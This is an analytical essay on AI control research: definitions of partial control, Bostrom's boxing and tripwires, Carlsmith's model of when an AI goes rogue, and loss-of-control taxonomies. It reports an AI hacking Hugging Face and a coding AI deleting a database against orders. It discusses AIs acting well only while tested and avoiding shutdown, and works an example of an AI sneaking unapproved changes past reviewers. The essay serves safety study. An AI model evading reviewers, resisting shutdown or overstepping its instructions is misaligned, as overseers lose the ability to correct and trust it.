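# Assuming that a superhuman AI can be partly controlled, before one exists

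## What the assumption says and why people make it

AI control research is the study of how people could stay in charge of artificial intelligence systems more capable than they are. Its main subject is superhuman AI, which would outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026 nobody has built one, so researchers have to reason about a machine they cannot examine. Most start by assuming that people will be able to control it at least in part. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, noted that all safety research on highly capable machines presupposes that the problem is solvable, and that no one had rigorously shown this. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, doubts that full control is possible.

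### The terms

Definitions of superhuman AI differ in their details. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt its development, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). Many writers say "superintelligence", though some of them mean a system even further ahead of people. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) points out that there is no agreed technical threshold for it. An AI that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is superhuman only at chess, and it poses little difficulty. Yampolskiy's example of complete control is a tic-tac-toe program whose source code a person can check in full.

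A person or group has control if they can set goals and reliably achieve them, in this case through an AI or despite it. Control is partial if it covers some of what the AI does or causes, with some reliability and for some time.

Alignment is the state in which an AI's aims fit what its principals want, the principals being the people or organisation it works for. Yampolskiy reproduces a formal version by a writer named Worley. Take a person H, an AI A and a set of choices X, and let U be the value that each of them puts on a choice. The AI is aligned with the person over X if, for every pair of choices x and y in X,

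U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Under this formula, an AI is aligned with a person if it likes y at least as much as x whenever the person does. Even an AI that is indifferent between all the choices meets this condition. The formula does show that alignment holds over a particular set of choices. An AI might share its principals' preferences about how to write software but disagree with them about whether anyone should switch it off.

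Control is different from alignment. For example, a misaligned AI may still be under control if it runs on an isolated computer. An aligned AI that has stopped taking instructions could also give its principals everything they now want, but they would not control it because they could no longer set it a new goal.

Scalable oversight means using weaker judges to supervise stronger AI systems, for instance by having one AI point out flaws in another's work so that a person can rule on them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But the reviewing AI may also be able to hide what it is doing.

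### The control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard account of the control problem in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) takes its definition from the book and describes the problem as how a project that builds a superintelligence can ensure that it will not harm the project's interests. Economists call the ordinary form of this the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes the familiar problem a sponsor has with the developers it employs from the new one the developers have with their AI. Employers can usually judge employees by watching how they behave. Bostrom thought that developers could not rely on this with an AI, because an AI with aims of its own has reason to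 behave well while it is too weak to get away with misbehaving.

Bostrom divided the remaining methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) divides the mechanisms for getting a superintelligence to act in people's interests into the same two classes.

Bostrom's list of capability control methods includes boxing, which confines the system to a few approved channels, and incentives, which arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Developers could also stunt the system by limiting its faculties or its information, or set tripwires, which are tests that run without its knowledge and trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. But a boxed AI needs some contact with the world to be useful, and a strong AI that has been stunted may still infer a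 great deal from the little information it has. Motivation selection includes writing goals or rules directly into the system. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) quotes Bostrom on another form of it, designs that "severely limit the scope of the agent's ambitions and activities".

Capability control and motivation selection have opposite weaknesses. *Superintelligence Safety* applies requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do, to both and finds that existing practice would probably suffice for capability control, while motivation selection looks much harder. Yet Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. The reading group makes the same criticism in its notes, saying that boxes and tripwires stall a superintelligence without letting anyone use it fully. But the group also suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because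 a constrained AI might be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the two halves option control and motivation control, which are clearer names. He complains that most discussion focuses on the extremes, either an AI with completely aligned motives or safeguards that would hold against arbitrarily bad ones. People have mostly dealt with each other by relying on some of both, as when a bank trusts its cashiers up to a point and also counts the money in the till.

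Whichever method developers choose, they need it early. Bostrom's reason is that a superintelligent AI could have such a decisive advantage that constraining it might be impossible, according to an essay from the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology.

### Believing it, betting on it, taking it as given

People who say that humans can partly control a superhuman AI may hold any of three attitudes to the claim, and they often don't say which. An everyday example shows the difference. An engineer has to design a factory floor for a heavy press that nobody has weighed, because the maker is still building it. The engineer puts the load at 40 tonnes.

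She may believe the figure. She has looked up the maker's earlier presses, which all weigh a little under 40 tonnes, and she would give the same figure if a stranger with no stake in the factory asked what the new one will weigh. Her belief should depend only on evidence, and the client's urgent need for the floor to hold is not evidence that the press will be lighter.

She may bet that 40 tonnes is enough. Suppose she puts the chance at two in three, but the client would lose a season's production if she delayed, so she orders the concrete. A bet can make sense at poor odds if the possible gain is large enough and the loss is bearable, so the choice then depends on the stakes and who bears them.

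Or she may take the figure as a working premise, a claim that someone treats as given for a stated purpose, without believing it, and can later withdraw. (Philosophers call a closely related attitude acceptance.) She writes "assume 40 tonnes" at the top of a calculation sheet and works out the beams and columns from there. She can do this even if she suspects the real figure is 50, because she can still learn from the calculations what a floor for a 40-tonne load would require and which parts of the design depend on the number.

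Then the press arrives and weighs 55 tonnes. The belief was false, and the bet is lost, leaving the client with a floor that may crack. Someone can correct the sheet with a new number and an afternoon's work, provided that nobody has poured concrete based on it. If somebody has, the premise had already become a bet, whether or not anyone had considered the odds.

All three attitudes turn up in the argument about AI. When Bostrom's book was new, the writer Kevin Kelly believed in control with few reservations. *Superintelligence 13* quotes Kelly calling it an engineering problem: if an AI makes decisions that people regret, "then we change their algorithms". Part of Kelly's evidence was that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That evidence no longer holds, because in 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according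 to CBS News. Others believe nearly the opposite of Kelly. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, thinks controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

The leading developers' position looks more like a bet. In the introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The developers hope that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, add that none of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie to get high scores can yet be counted on to work. Christiano describes this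 bet but does not recommend it. He wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The phrase fits because most of the people who would bear the loss never agreed to the bet.

*Superintelligence Safety* uses the claim as a premise. It takes Bostrom's methods as given and examines whether requirements engineers could specify each one. Readers who think all the methods would fail can still use the answers.

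### Why researchers make the assumption

Researchers assume that a superhuman AI can be partly controlled because they cannot design a tripwire or a training method while supposing that all such methods are useless. They also cannot wait to test the assumption on the finished AI, because the methods have to be ready before it is.

Yampolskiy objects that this gets the order wrong, because computer scientists normally show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones before they invest in solving it. The objection is weakened by the lack of an exact statement of the control problem, which the problems in those classes have. Yampolskiy's own paper collects more than thirty definitions of the problem and related terms, and adds its own. It also quotes an answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the subject, who argues that calling control impossible is a claim about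 every approach anyone will ever think of, and that one working counterexample would refute it. This argument justifies looking for a solution before giving up, but it gives no reason to expect success. Yudkowsky thought the problem was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be impossible.

The word "partly" makes the assumption easier to accept. Even Yampolskiy thinks some types of control are probably possible in some situations, but disputes their value because, where the stakes include human extinction, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A critic can therefore accept the assumption and still reject most of what people want to do with it.

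Anyone who makes this assumption has three tasks, and the engineer faces a smaller version of each. She has to describe a press that does not exist yet, well enough to know which of its properties affect the floor. She has to justify writing 40 tonnes rather than 20 or 80. And she has to revise the figure when better information comes, which is much easier if she noted beforehand what would count as better information. Describing a superhuman AI is harder, because there may be no earlier model of the same kind to measure.

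### How long there may be to reason in advance

At the end of 2026, AI is superhuman in some fields but not in all. It is most clearly superhuman in mathematics. Christiano argues that AI brought more advances there in October than the previous decade had, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits what they can do in a job. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

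The forecast that has drawn most attention comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to superhuman AI as defined above. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and relies on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align even the AI researcher they expect first, one good enough that a company would prefer it to all its human researchers.

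The group's forecasts have changed a great deal. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 the group's model predicted superintelligence in 2034. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up as large as the one it now infers a probability of under 4%. Since one report changed the forecast this much, another could reverse the change.

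Forecasts published since then cover a wide range. On 16 November Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives 10–20%. They disagree about a feedback loop in which better AI finds ways to get more research out of the same chips and data, and that research produces still better AI. Erdil doubts that the evidence shows the loop running for long before it stops, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

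Recent progress is some evidence against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, with company leaders the main exception. That is a short record, and it covers milestones well below superhuman AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Because of this uncertainty, he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

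## Stating what "partial control" means

The engineer's figure of 40 tonnes is a useful assumption because weighing can show that it is wrong. "People could partly control a superhuman AI" is so vague that no observation could contradict it, so researchers who assume it will never find out if they are wrong. Suppose an AI ignores every instruction but stops when somebody cuts the power. Anyone defending the claim can say that people still partly control it. If the AI then copies itself to another data centre, they can point out that it still answers questions.

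### A form with five blanks

The claim becomes testable once its author says who controls, what they control, against which disturbances, how reliably and for how long. Together the five entries make a sentence:

*[Who] can bring about whatever they choose within [what], despite [which disturbances], with [what reliability], for [how long].*

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office that somebody wants to keep within 2°C of 20°C. In the form, the claim might be that the building's manager can hold the office at any temperature she picks between 18 and 22°C on 95% of working days until next autumn, as long as it is between −10 and 35°C outside. A thermometer and a calendar are enough to test this. The claim is false if the office sits at 15°C for most of a mild January. It is not refuted if the office drops to 15°C because a blizzard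 has brought −25°C, since it doesn't cover such weather, so tenants in a place with blizzards would need a stronger claim.

In symbols, let G be the set of goals the group might choose, D the set of disturbances, r the reliability and T the period. The group has control if, for every goal g in G and every disturbance d in D, on each occasion within T,

P(outcome fits g, given that the group aims at g and d occurs) ≥ r.

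The formula covers every goal in G because one good outcome does not show control. If the office stays at 20°C whatever the manager does, she finds that out only when she tries to raise it to 22°C. Chin and colleagues' own definition of control also excludes outcomes that happen whatever people do, such as the sunrise. It also excludes outcomes that are possible but that nobody can bring about reliably, such as winning the lottery without cheating.

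A claim is stronger if G or D is larger, r is higher or T is longer. Control can therefore be partial in several ways, some of which can't be compared on a common scale. One laboratory might be able to stop its AI at any time for years but not steer it, while another might steer its AI precisely for a month and then lose control of it altogether. Which laboratory has more control depends on what the control is needed for.

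### Who sets the goals, and which goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them. They wrote the paper because they think even long discussions of losing control to AI rarely establish what control is. The goals may be set by a person, a company or a group as loose as a research community, and one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. Control also depends on the level of the goal. A delivery company controls when its parcels arrive but leaves the steering to the driver, and a shepherd with a dog can move the flock without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which gives "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the available system s is good enough to reach it reliably. The answer can be yes for one goal and no for another, even when one is a step towards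 the other.

On this account, the control people might lose is over things they care about, such as the food supply, and controlling the AI is only one way to keep that control. People might keep the food supply secure without being able to direct every AI. They might also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if courts receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that judges can't decide cases.

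Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines loss of control differently. It means that AIs have "gone rogue", seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and have become the dominant actors on the planet. The loss is partial if rogue AIs take only a fraction of civilisation. A voluntary handover does not count. If a country freely gave its courts, companies and army to AIs that never disobeyed an order they were designed to follow, Carlsmith would say that no loss of control had occurred, though he adds that the result may still be bad. Chin and colleagues would ask whether the citizens could still set a new goal and achieve it. They might well be unable to, so the two definitions can classify the same case differently.

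The definition from Chin and colleagues also has a gap, because a company can easily stay in control by setting easier goals. They deliberately leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, since a trip to the moon was an implausible goal for most of history and a sensible one by the 1960s. A company that has given up steering its AI, and now only requires it to stay within the electricity budget, therefore reliably achieves every goal it sets. The paper addresses this by also counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as a partial loss of control. Applying that rule requires a record of which goals the company could have set before, which writing down G in advance provides.

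A goal can also stand for different things, depending on how closely the AI should follow the words. Yampolskiy separates four types of control by imagining a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car:

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
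- Under delegated control it does not wait for a command. It drives to the gym, having decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The best type of control depends on why the passenger is speaking. Someone who has just seen a child run into the road needs the car to take the words almost literally, because a car that looked for a rest stop could hit the child. Delegated control is an odd type to include, because the passenger no longer sets any goal. Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in this case.

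The four types describe what happens after a single command. They leave out how often the car responds correctly, whether it will still respond to commands next year, and who may give them. Yampolskiy addresses that last question elsewhere in the paper, writing that "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it." He builds on this to argue that nobody gets both control and safety, because humans in charge may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI is in charge, humans are not.

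The dilemma is less persuasive when control can be divided between the two sides. A passenger can choose the destination and keep the power to stop while the car controls how hard it brakes, and the car's owner can forbid both to exceed the speed limit. The passenger may still be malicious, but this division limits what they can do, and that limit belongs in the entry for what the passenger controls.

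### Disturbances, and the AI as one of them

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control, drawing on management theory and on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The controller must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. The controller's system needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. It also needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, its parts' goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole.

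In the heating system, the loop and the capacity can each fail. A thermostat that takes one reading a year makes the loop useless, however powerful the boiler is. A boiler that can't keep up in a blizzard lacks capacity. A strong boiler that someone has set never to run at full power also lacks capacity, because only the capacity the system will actually use counts.

Alignment matters when the parts have goals of their own, as the delivery company's drivers do, and only where those goals interact. The company has reason to mind if a driver wants to sell the parcels, but not if the driver wants to learn the guitar after work. It can rarely change a driver's goals directly, so it offers bonuses and sets rules. According to the paper, this has a drawback, because rules that keep drivers in line also make them less able to deal with the unexpected.

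The disturbances to a heating system all come from outside it, and none are deliberate. Work on AI also has to allow for outside disturbances, such as software bugs, thieves and hurried competitors, but the AI itself may be a disturbance too. If its aims differ from those of the people in charge, it has a reason to look for situations they did not prepare for. A claim that people can control an AI "under normal conditions" leaves this out, so the entry for disturbances should list what the AI might deliberately try.

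Whether it tries depends on its motives and its options, the targets of motivation control and option control. Carlsmith analyses the AI's decision as a comparison between its best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. Let p be the chance that going rogue would succeed, S the value the AI places on success, F the value it places on failure, c its aversion to what it would have to do on the way, and N the value of the best non-rogue option. Then it has no reason to go rogue as long as

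pS + (1 − p)F − c < N.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. Suppose success is worth 100 to her, getting caught −50 and honest work 0, and her distaste for stealing subtracts 5 whether or not she is caught. She stays honest if her chance of success is below about 37%. If a better upbringing had raised her distaste to 40, she would stay honest at any chance below 60%. The company could then manage with weaker option control, in this case security, because of her stronger scruples, which are the result of motivation control.

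In her case a moderate amount of each is enough, and Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI neglect this middle ground. But the middle ground disappears if the AI is strong enough. When p is close to 1, failure drops out of the formula. An AI with many ways to take over can also choose one that it has few scruples about, so c shrinks too. Its choice then depends on whether it prefers S to N, and a slight preference is enough. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not certain, that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if capabilities rose very fast. Somewhat weaker AIs would already exist by then and could be working on security and monitoring.

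An AI that never goes rogue may still do bad work, so the inequality covers only part of control. Carlsmith adds that people will get useful work out of an AI only if doing the task the way they want is also the best of its non-rogue options. Motivation control and option control are ways of getting control, but someone still has to specify how much control they provide, to whom and until when.

### How reliably, and for how long

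Official definitions of losing control differ most over reliability and duration. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) tests both definitions on a real incident, in which a coding AI wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers the incident, because the user could not reliably direct the AI, but the international report's definition does not, because the user easily regained control.

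Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, don't believe the drafters of the European code meant to include such cases. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

They propose sorting losses of control by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence has two parts, since someone must stop the AI from doing more damage and must also stop the process it has already started. They compare it to halting a row of dominoes as it falls, which is different from standing the fallen ones up again. This gives them three categories:

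- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database is an example.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline and slowly recover.
- A strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

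To see which category writers on the subject have in mind, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight were bounded losses and four were extinctions. They set the lower limit for bounded losses at about $1.4 billion, a figure from a US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. The least damaging scenario would cost about $30 billion. They conclude that writers generally use "loss of control" for events much larger than anything AI has caused so far.

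The result is weaker than the number of works suggests. The filter removed 28 of the 40 scenarios and favoured extinction, which the researchers admit is unusually easy to price. They also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely specified how long the harm would last. All 12 points therefore lie on a straight line, and the chart can't show a severe but brief disaster or a mild but permanent loss. Mild but permanent losses may matter a great deal for partial control. If people slowly lost influence over a growing economy, the economic damage might be zero. The researchers left out this kind of disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain to price.

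Severity measures what happens when a claim of control fails, so it does not need its own blank, but it does help in choosing the reliability. A 5% failure rate is fine for office heating but intolerable for anything that could end in extinction. To account for persistence, the entry for duration should also specify how long a lapse may last before the claim counts as false. A laboratory that loses contact with its AI for ten minutes is in a different position from one that never regains it.

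It may be hard to tell when a lapse began. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which people might already be on course for a disaster before any damage appears. A claim about duration is therefore safer if it relies on a regular check, such as a monthly test of whether the AI stops when ordered to.

On how long control must last, Carlsmith distinguishes several standards that people conflate when they talk about solving the alignment problem. Permanent safety means that control is never lost. Near-term safety means that it isn't lost in roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligence. Safety at all scales means that people could go on to build the most powerful AI possible without losing control of it. His own definition requires only that someone has built superintelligent AI agents and can safely get their main benefits, and that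 no loss of control has happened yet.

This means someone could solve the problem as Carlsmith defines it and still lose control a year later, perhaps to another company's AI. He accepts this because he thinks people now can't plan for every later AI, and their best chance is to get help from the first superintelligent ones. That makes the period short, but much depends on what happens at the end of it.

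### A case where the mathematics is exact

Engineers have a precise notion of partial control for simple systems, and it shows when such control is enough. Take a system whose state at time t is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. A controller chooses an input u(t) at each step, and the state changes by the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with A = diag(0.5, 1.1) and B = (1, 0).

The matrix A describes how the state changes when left alone, and B describes where the input enters. Written out, the rule is

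x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t).

The controller can set x₁ to any value in one step by choosing u(t) as that value minus 0.5x₁(t), but no input affects x₂. The standard test for full control is to find the rank of the controllability matrix, whose columns are B and AB. The rank is the number of independent directions in which inputs can push the state. Here the columns are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), which point the same way, so the rank is 1, and full control of a two-number state needs a rank of 2.

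The state x₂ grows by 10% a step whatever the controller does with x₁, so after ten steps it is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 times as large. If the growth factor is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the controllability matrix is unchanged, with rank 1, but after ten steps x₂ has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its starting value. Engineers call this second system stabilisable, because the part they can't control decays by itself. The controller has the same power in both systems, but partial control is enough only when the uncontrolled part is harmless by itself, as it is in the second.

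Even a growing part can be tolerable if the job ends soon enough. If x₂ starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1.1 each step, and does no damage below 10, it stays harmless for 24 steps. This system is therefore good enough for a job that takes 20 steps.

A small change shows the limits of the rank test. Let x₁ have a slight effect on x₂, so that

x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t) + 0.01x₁(t).

The columns of the controllability matrix are now (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.01), so the rank is 2 and the system is fully controllable by the textbook test. But if x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 1, bringing x₂ to zero in two steps takes a first input of −121. If the controller can only use inputs between −1 and 1, then x₁, starting from zero, stays between −2 and 2 and can push x₂ by at most 0.02 a step. Once x₂ is above 0.2, it grows by more than that each step, and the controller can never bring it back down. As with the boiler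 in the blizzard, the controller can affect x₂, but not strongly enough to control it.

In a textbook control problem, someone has already listed the numbers that make up the state and measured A and B. Nobody can list the variables that determine what a superhuman AI will do, so nobody can calculate which of them are out of reach. The textbook rule is also fixed, whereas an AI that changes its own methods, or builds another AI, is changing A while the controller works. These differences weaken the close comparison that some engineers draw between the two problems. Yampolskiy quotes one, Chong, who describes AI control as a problem of "controlling controllers" and finds it not all that different, in principle, from the problems in control textbooks.

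Another difference is that x₂ grows at 1.1 both during a test and afterwards. An AI that knows it is being tested might behave as if the figure were 0.9, then grow at 1.1 once the test is over.

The equations also take the goal as given. Chin and colleagues think engineering definitions fit institutions badly, for this and other reasons. A teacher can be in control of a class without any physical means of moving the pupils, who have goals of their own. Two theorists, Watson and Brezovec, go further and argue that nobody ever controls a social system from outside. In their view, outsiders can only disturb a system and, at best, attune themselves to how it works. Chin and colleagues reply that this attunement, which includes watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control.

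We therefore can't use the linear system to determine whether people could control a superhuman AI. But it does show that anyone who claims partial control needs to explain what the part they don't control will do when left alone.

### An AI that designs its successor's training

Suppose a laboratory has an AI that is better than any human at AI research. It is superhuman in that field, but perhaps not in others. The laboratory asks it to design its successor's training. The AI chooses the data, writes the code and decides which behaviour to reward. People approve the plan and provide the computers.

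Help of this kind, if it is safe, is first on Carlsmith's list of benefits that would ease the transition to advanced AI. He includes the possibility that the AI reports it can't make the next AI safe. The example is also hard because the people who must approve the plan are worse at the work than the AI that wrote it.

Here is one way to fill in the form. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Blank | Entry | What would refute the claim |
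|---|---|---|
| Who | The head of training and nine reviewers, acting together | One reviewer, or the AI using a reviewer's password, can start the run alone |
| What | Whether the run starts, pauses or stops, and which behaviours from a written list the training rewards | The reviewers order a pause and the run continues |
| Against which disturbances | Ordinary bugs, pressure from a rival's launch, and attempts by the AI to slip in changes that nobody approved | Managers skip the review because a rival has announced a model |
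| How reliably | The reviewers catch at least 99 of every 100 unapproved changes before they take effect | In a long series of trials with planted changes, clearly more than 1 in 100 gets through |
| For how long | From the request to the end of the training run, 90 days | Any of the above happens on day 60 |

The claim of partial control is modest. It does not cover whether a foreign government steals the model or how capable the successor turns out to be. Most importantly, the reviewers control which behaviours the training rewards, but this may not determine what the successor ends up wanting.

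If the AI tries 50 unapproved changes and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the reviewers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. Whether this matters depends on what a single change can do, so anyone making the claim should say whether the 99% reliability applies to each change or to the whole run. Even for the weaker, per-change claim, the laboratory would have to plant 299 changes and catch every one to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 gets through. People would write the planted changes, and they may not think of the ones the AI would make.

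A plain instruction can go wrong here in the same ways as in the self-driving car example. Suppose the reviewers write, "Make sure we can switch the successor off." Under explicit control, the AI adds an off switch and does nothing else. Under implicit control, it also makes sure that using the switch won't corrupt the successor's work. Under aligned control, it understands the purpose of the instruction and also designs the training so that the successor won't resist. Under delegated control, it might decide that people would be better off with a successor they can't switch off. Each of the first three satisfies some reading of the instruction, so the reviewers need to say in advance which of the four they would accept.

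Option control here might mean cutting the AI's connection to the internet and requiring several people to unlock the computers. Motivation control would have come earlier, when the laboratory trained the AI that is now designing the successor. Neither helps much if the reviewers can't follow the plan. They could still stop the run, but they would have no good way of knowing when to, which is a failure of sensing in the control loop. The delivery company can leave the driving to its drivers because anyone can see whether a parcel has arrived, but a reviewer can't see as directly whether a successor has the aims it should have.

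The successor's aims correspond to x₂ in this example. If they differ slightly from what the laboratory wanted, and the successor goes on to design the next AI, the difference might grow or shrink with each generation. Carlsmith's approach requires that the difference not grow. He wants the first superintelligent AIs to be in what some researchers call a basin of corrigibility. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown, and an AI in the basin is well enough disposed to help keep its successors safe and correctable too. This corresponds to a figure below 1 in the linear system, and nobody has measured the figure for AI.

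The claim also expires on day 90. By then the successor may be the laboratory's best AI researcher, and the laboratory will want to ask it for the next design. The laboratory would then have to fill in the form again for a more capable AI, with the same ten reviewers.

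## Describing a system that nobody has built

Researchers who want to control a superhuman AI have to fill in the five blanks of a control claim for a machine they can't test. They are in a similar position to a doctor who has to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, and who therefore can't examine a patient, grow the germ, or try a drug.

Shimi (2022) points out in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* that other fields manage without direct access to what they study. Geologists and archaeologists investigate events that ended long ago, but if they get an explanation wrong, they can find another rock or pot and try again. Engineers depend on second tries even more. During the Apollo programme, engines blew up and metal sheets warped, and the engineers kept testing and repairing until the parts held. Shimi doubts that people working on very powerful AI can count on a second try, because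 the first serious failure might do damage that nobody can undo.

### Three substitutes for the real thing

Scientists normally learn by making a claim about the world and checking it, and engineers by building something and fixing what breaks. Without a superhuman AI, researchers have to adapt both methods. They tinker with today's AI, work out theories of idealised AI, or study intelligence in nature. These are epistemic strategies, or ways of producing knowledge, and each tends to mislead people in a different way.

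*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) mentions a result that came from tinkering. Researchers trained programs to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The programs learned to send the ball behind the wall, where it bounced around and cleared bricks by itself. This showed that training can produce a strategy the programs' designers did not expect. Drexler also thinks small surprises generally come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. But the Breakout programs could not leave the game and had nothing to gain by hiding the trick. Tinkering easily misleads people, because they see only what a weak system does where failure does little harm, and a stronger one may behave differently.

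Theory can cover systems that nobody can build. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, and Alex Turner and colleagues proved versions of this for simple mathematical worlds. In a toy case, an AI stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single outcome, in which people switch it off, and the right path leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three other outcomes. It can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome is on the right. An AI that always picks its best outcome would therefore avoid the off switch under three-quarters of the rankings.

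That share would be the AI's chance of avoiding the switch, 75%, only if developers picked its goals at random. In practice they train it towards particular goals, which may be among the other six rankings. Safe goals are still a minority in this calculation, so developers can't expect to hit one by accident.

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many people use contraception. We know from this one real case that a selection process can produce intelligent beings whose aims differ from what it selected for, but not that the same will happen with AI. Evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, inspect the result and start again. Drexler adds that an animal has to learn from its own life and exist continuously, while developers can pool the experience of many copies of an AI and run it only when they need it.

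The three strategies go wrong for different reasons, so a conclusion that all three support deserves more trust than one that rests on a single strategy.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

All this supposes that people can know something about an intelligence greater than their own. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a character with such an intelligence, and his editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, names the difficulty after him but argues that it does not leave people helpless.

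The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, because if they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. They could still be confident about the result because they knew that its moves were aimed at winning and that it was good at winning. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program gets stronger, people become more sure that it will win and less sure of its next move.

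Chess ratings show how confident such a prediction can be. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, compare the strongest program of 2024, rated 3643, with Magnus Carlsen's record human rating of 2882. Under the standard formula, a player who is rated d points higher has an expected score of

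1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. For a difference of 761 points this is 98.8%. The comparison is rough, since programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, but nobody needs to know a single move to make it.

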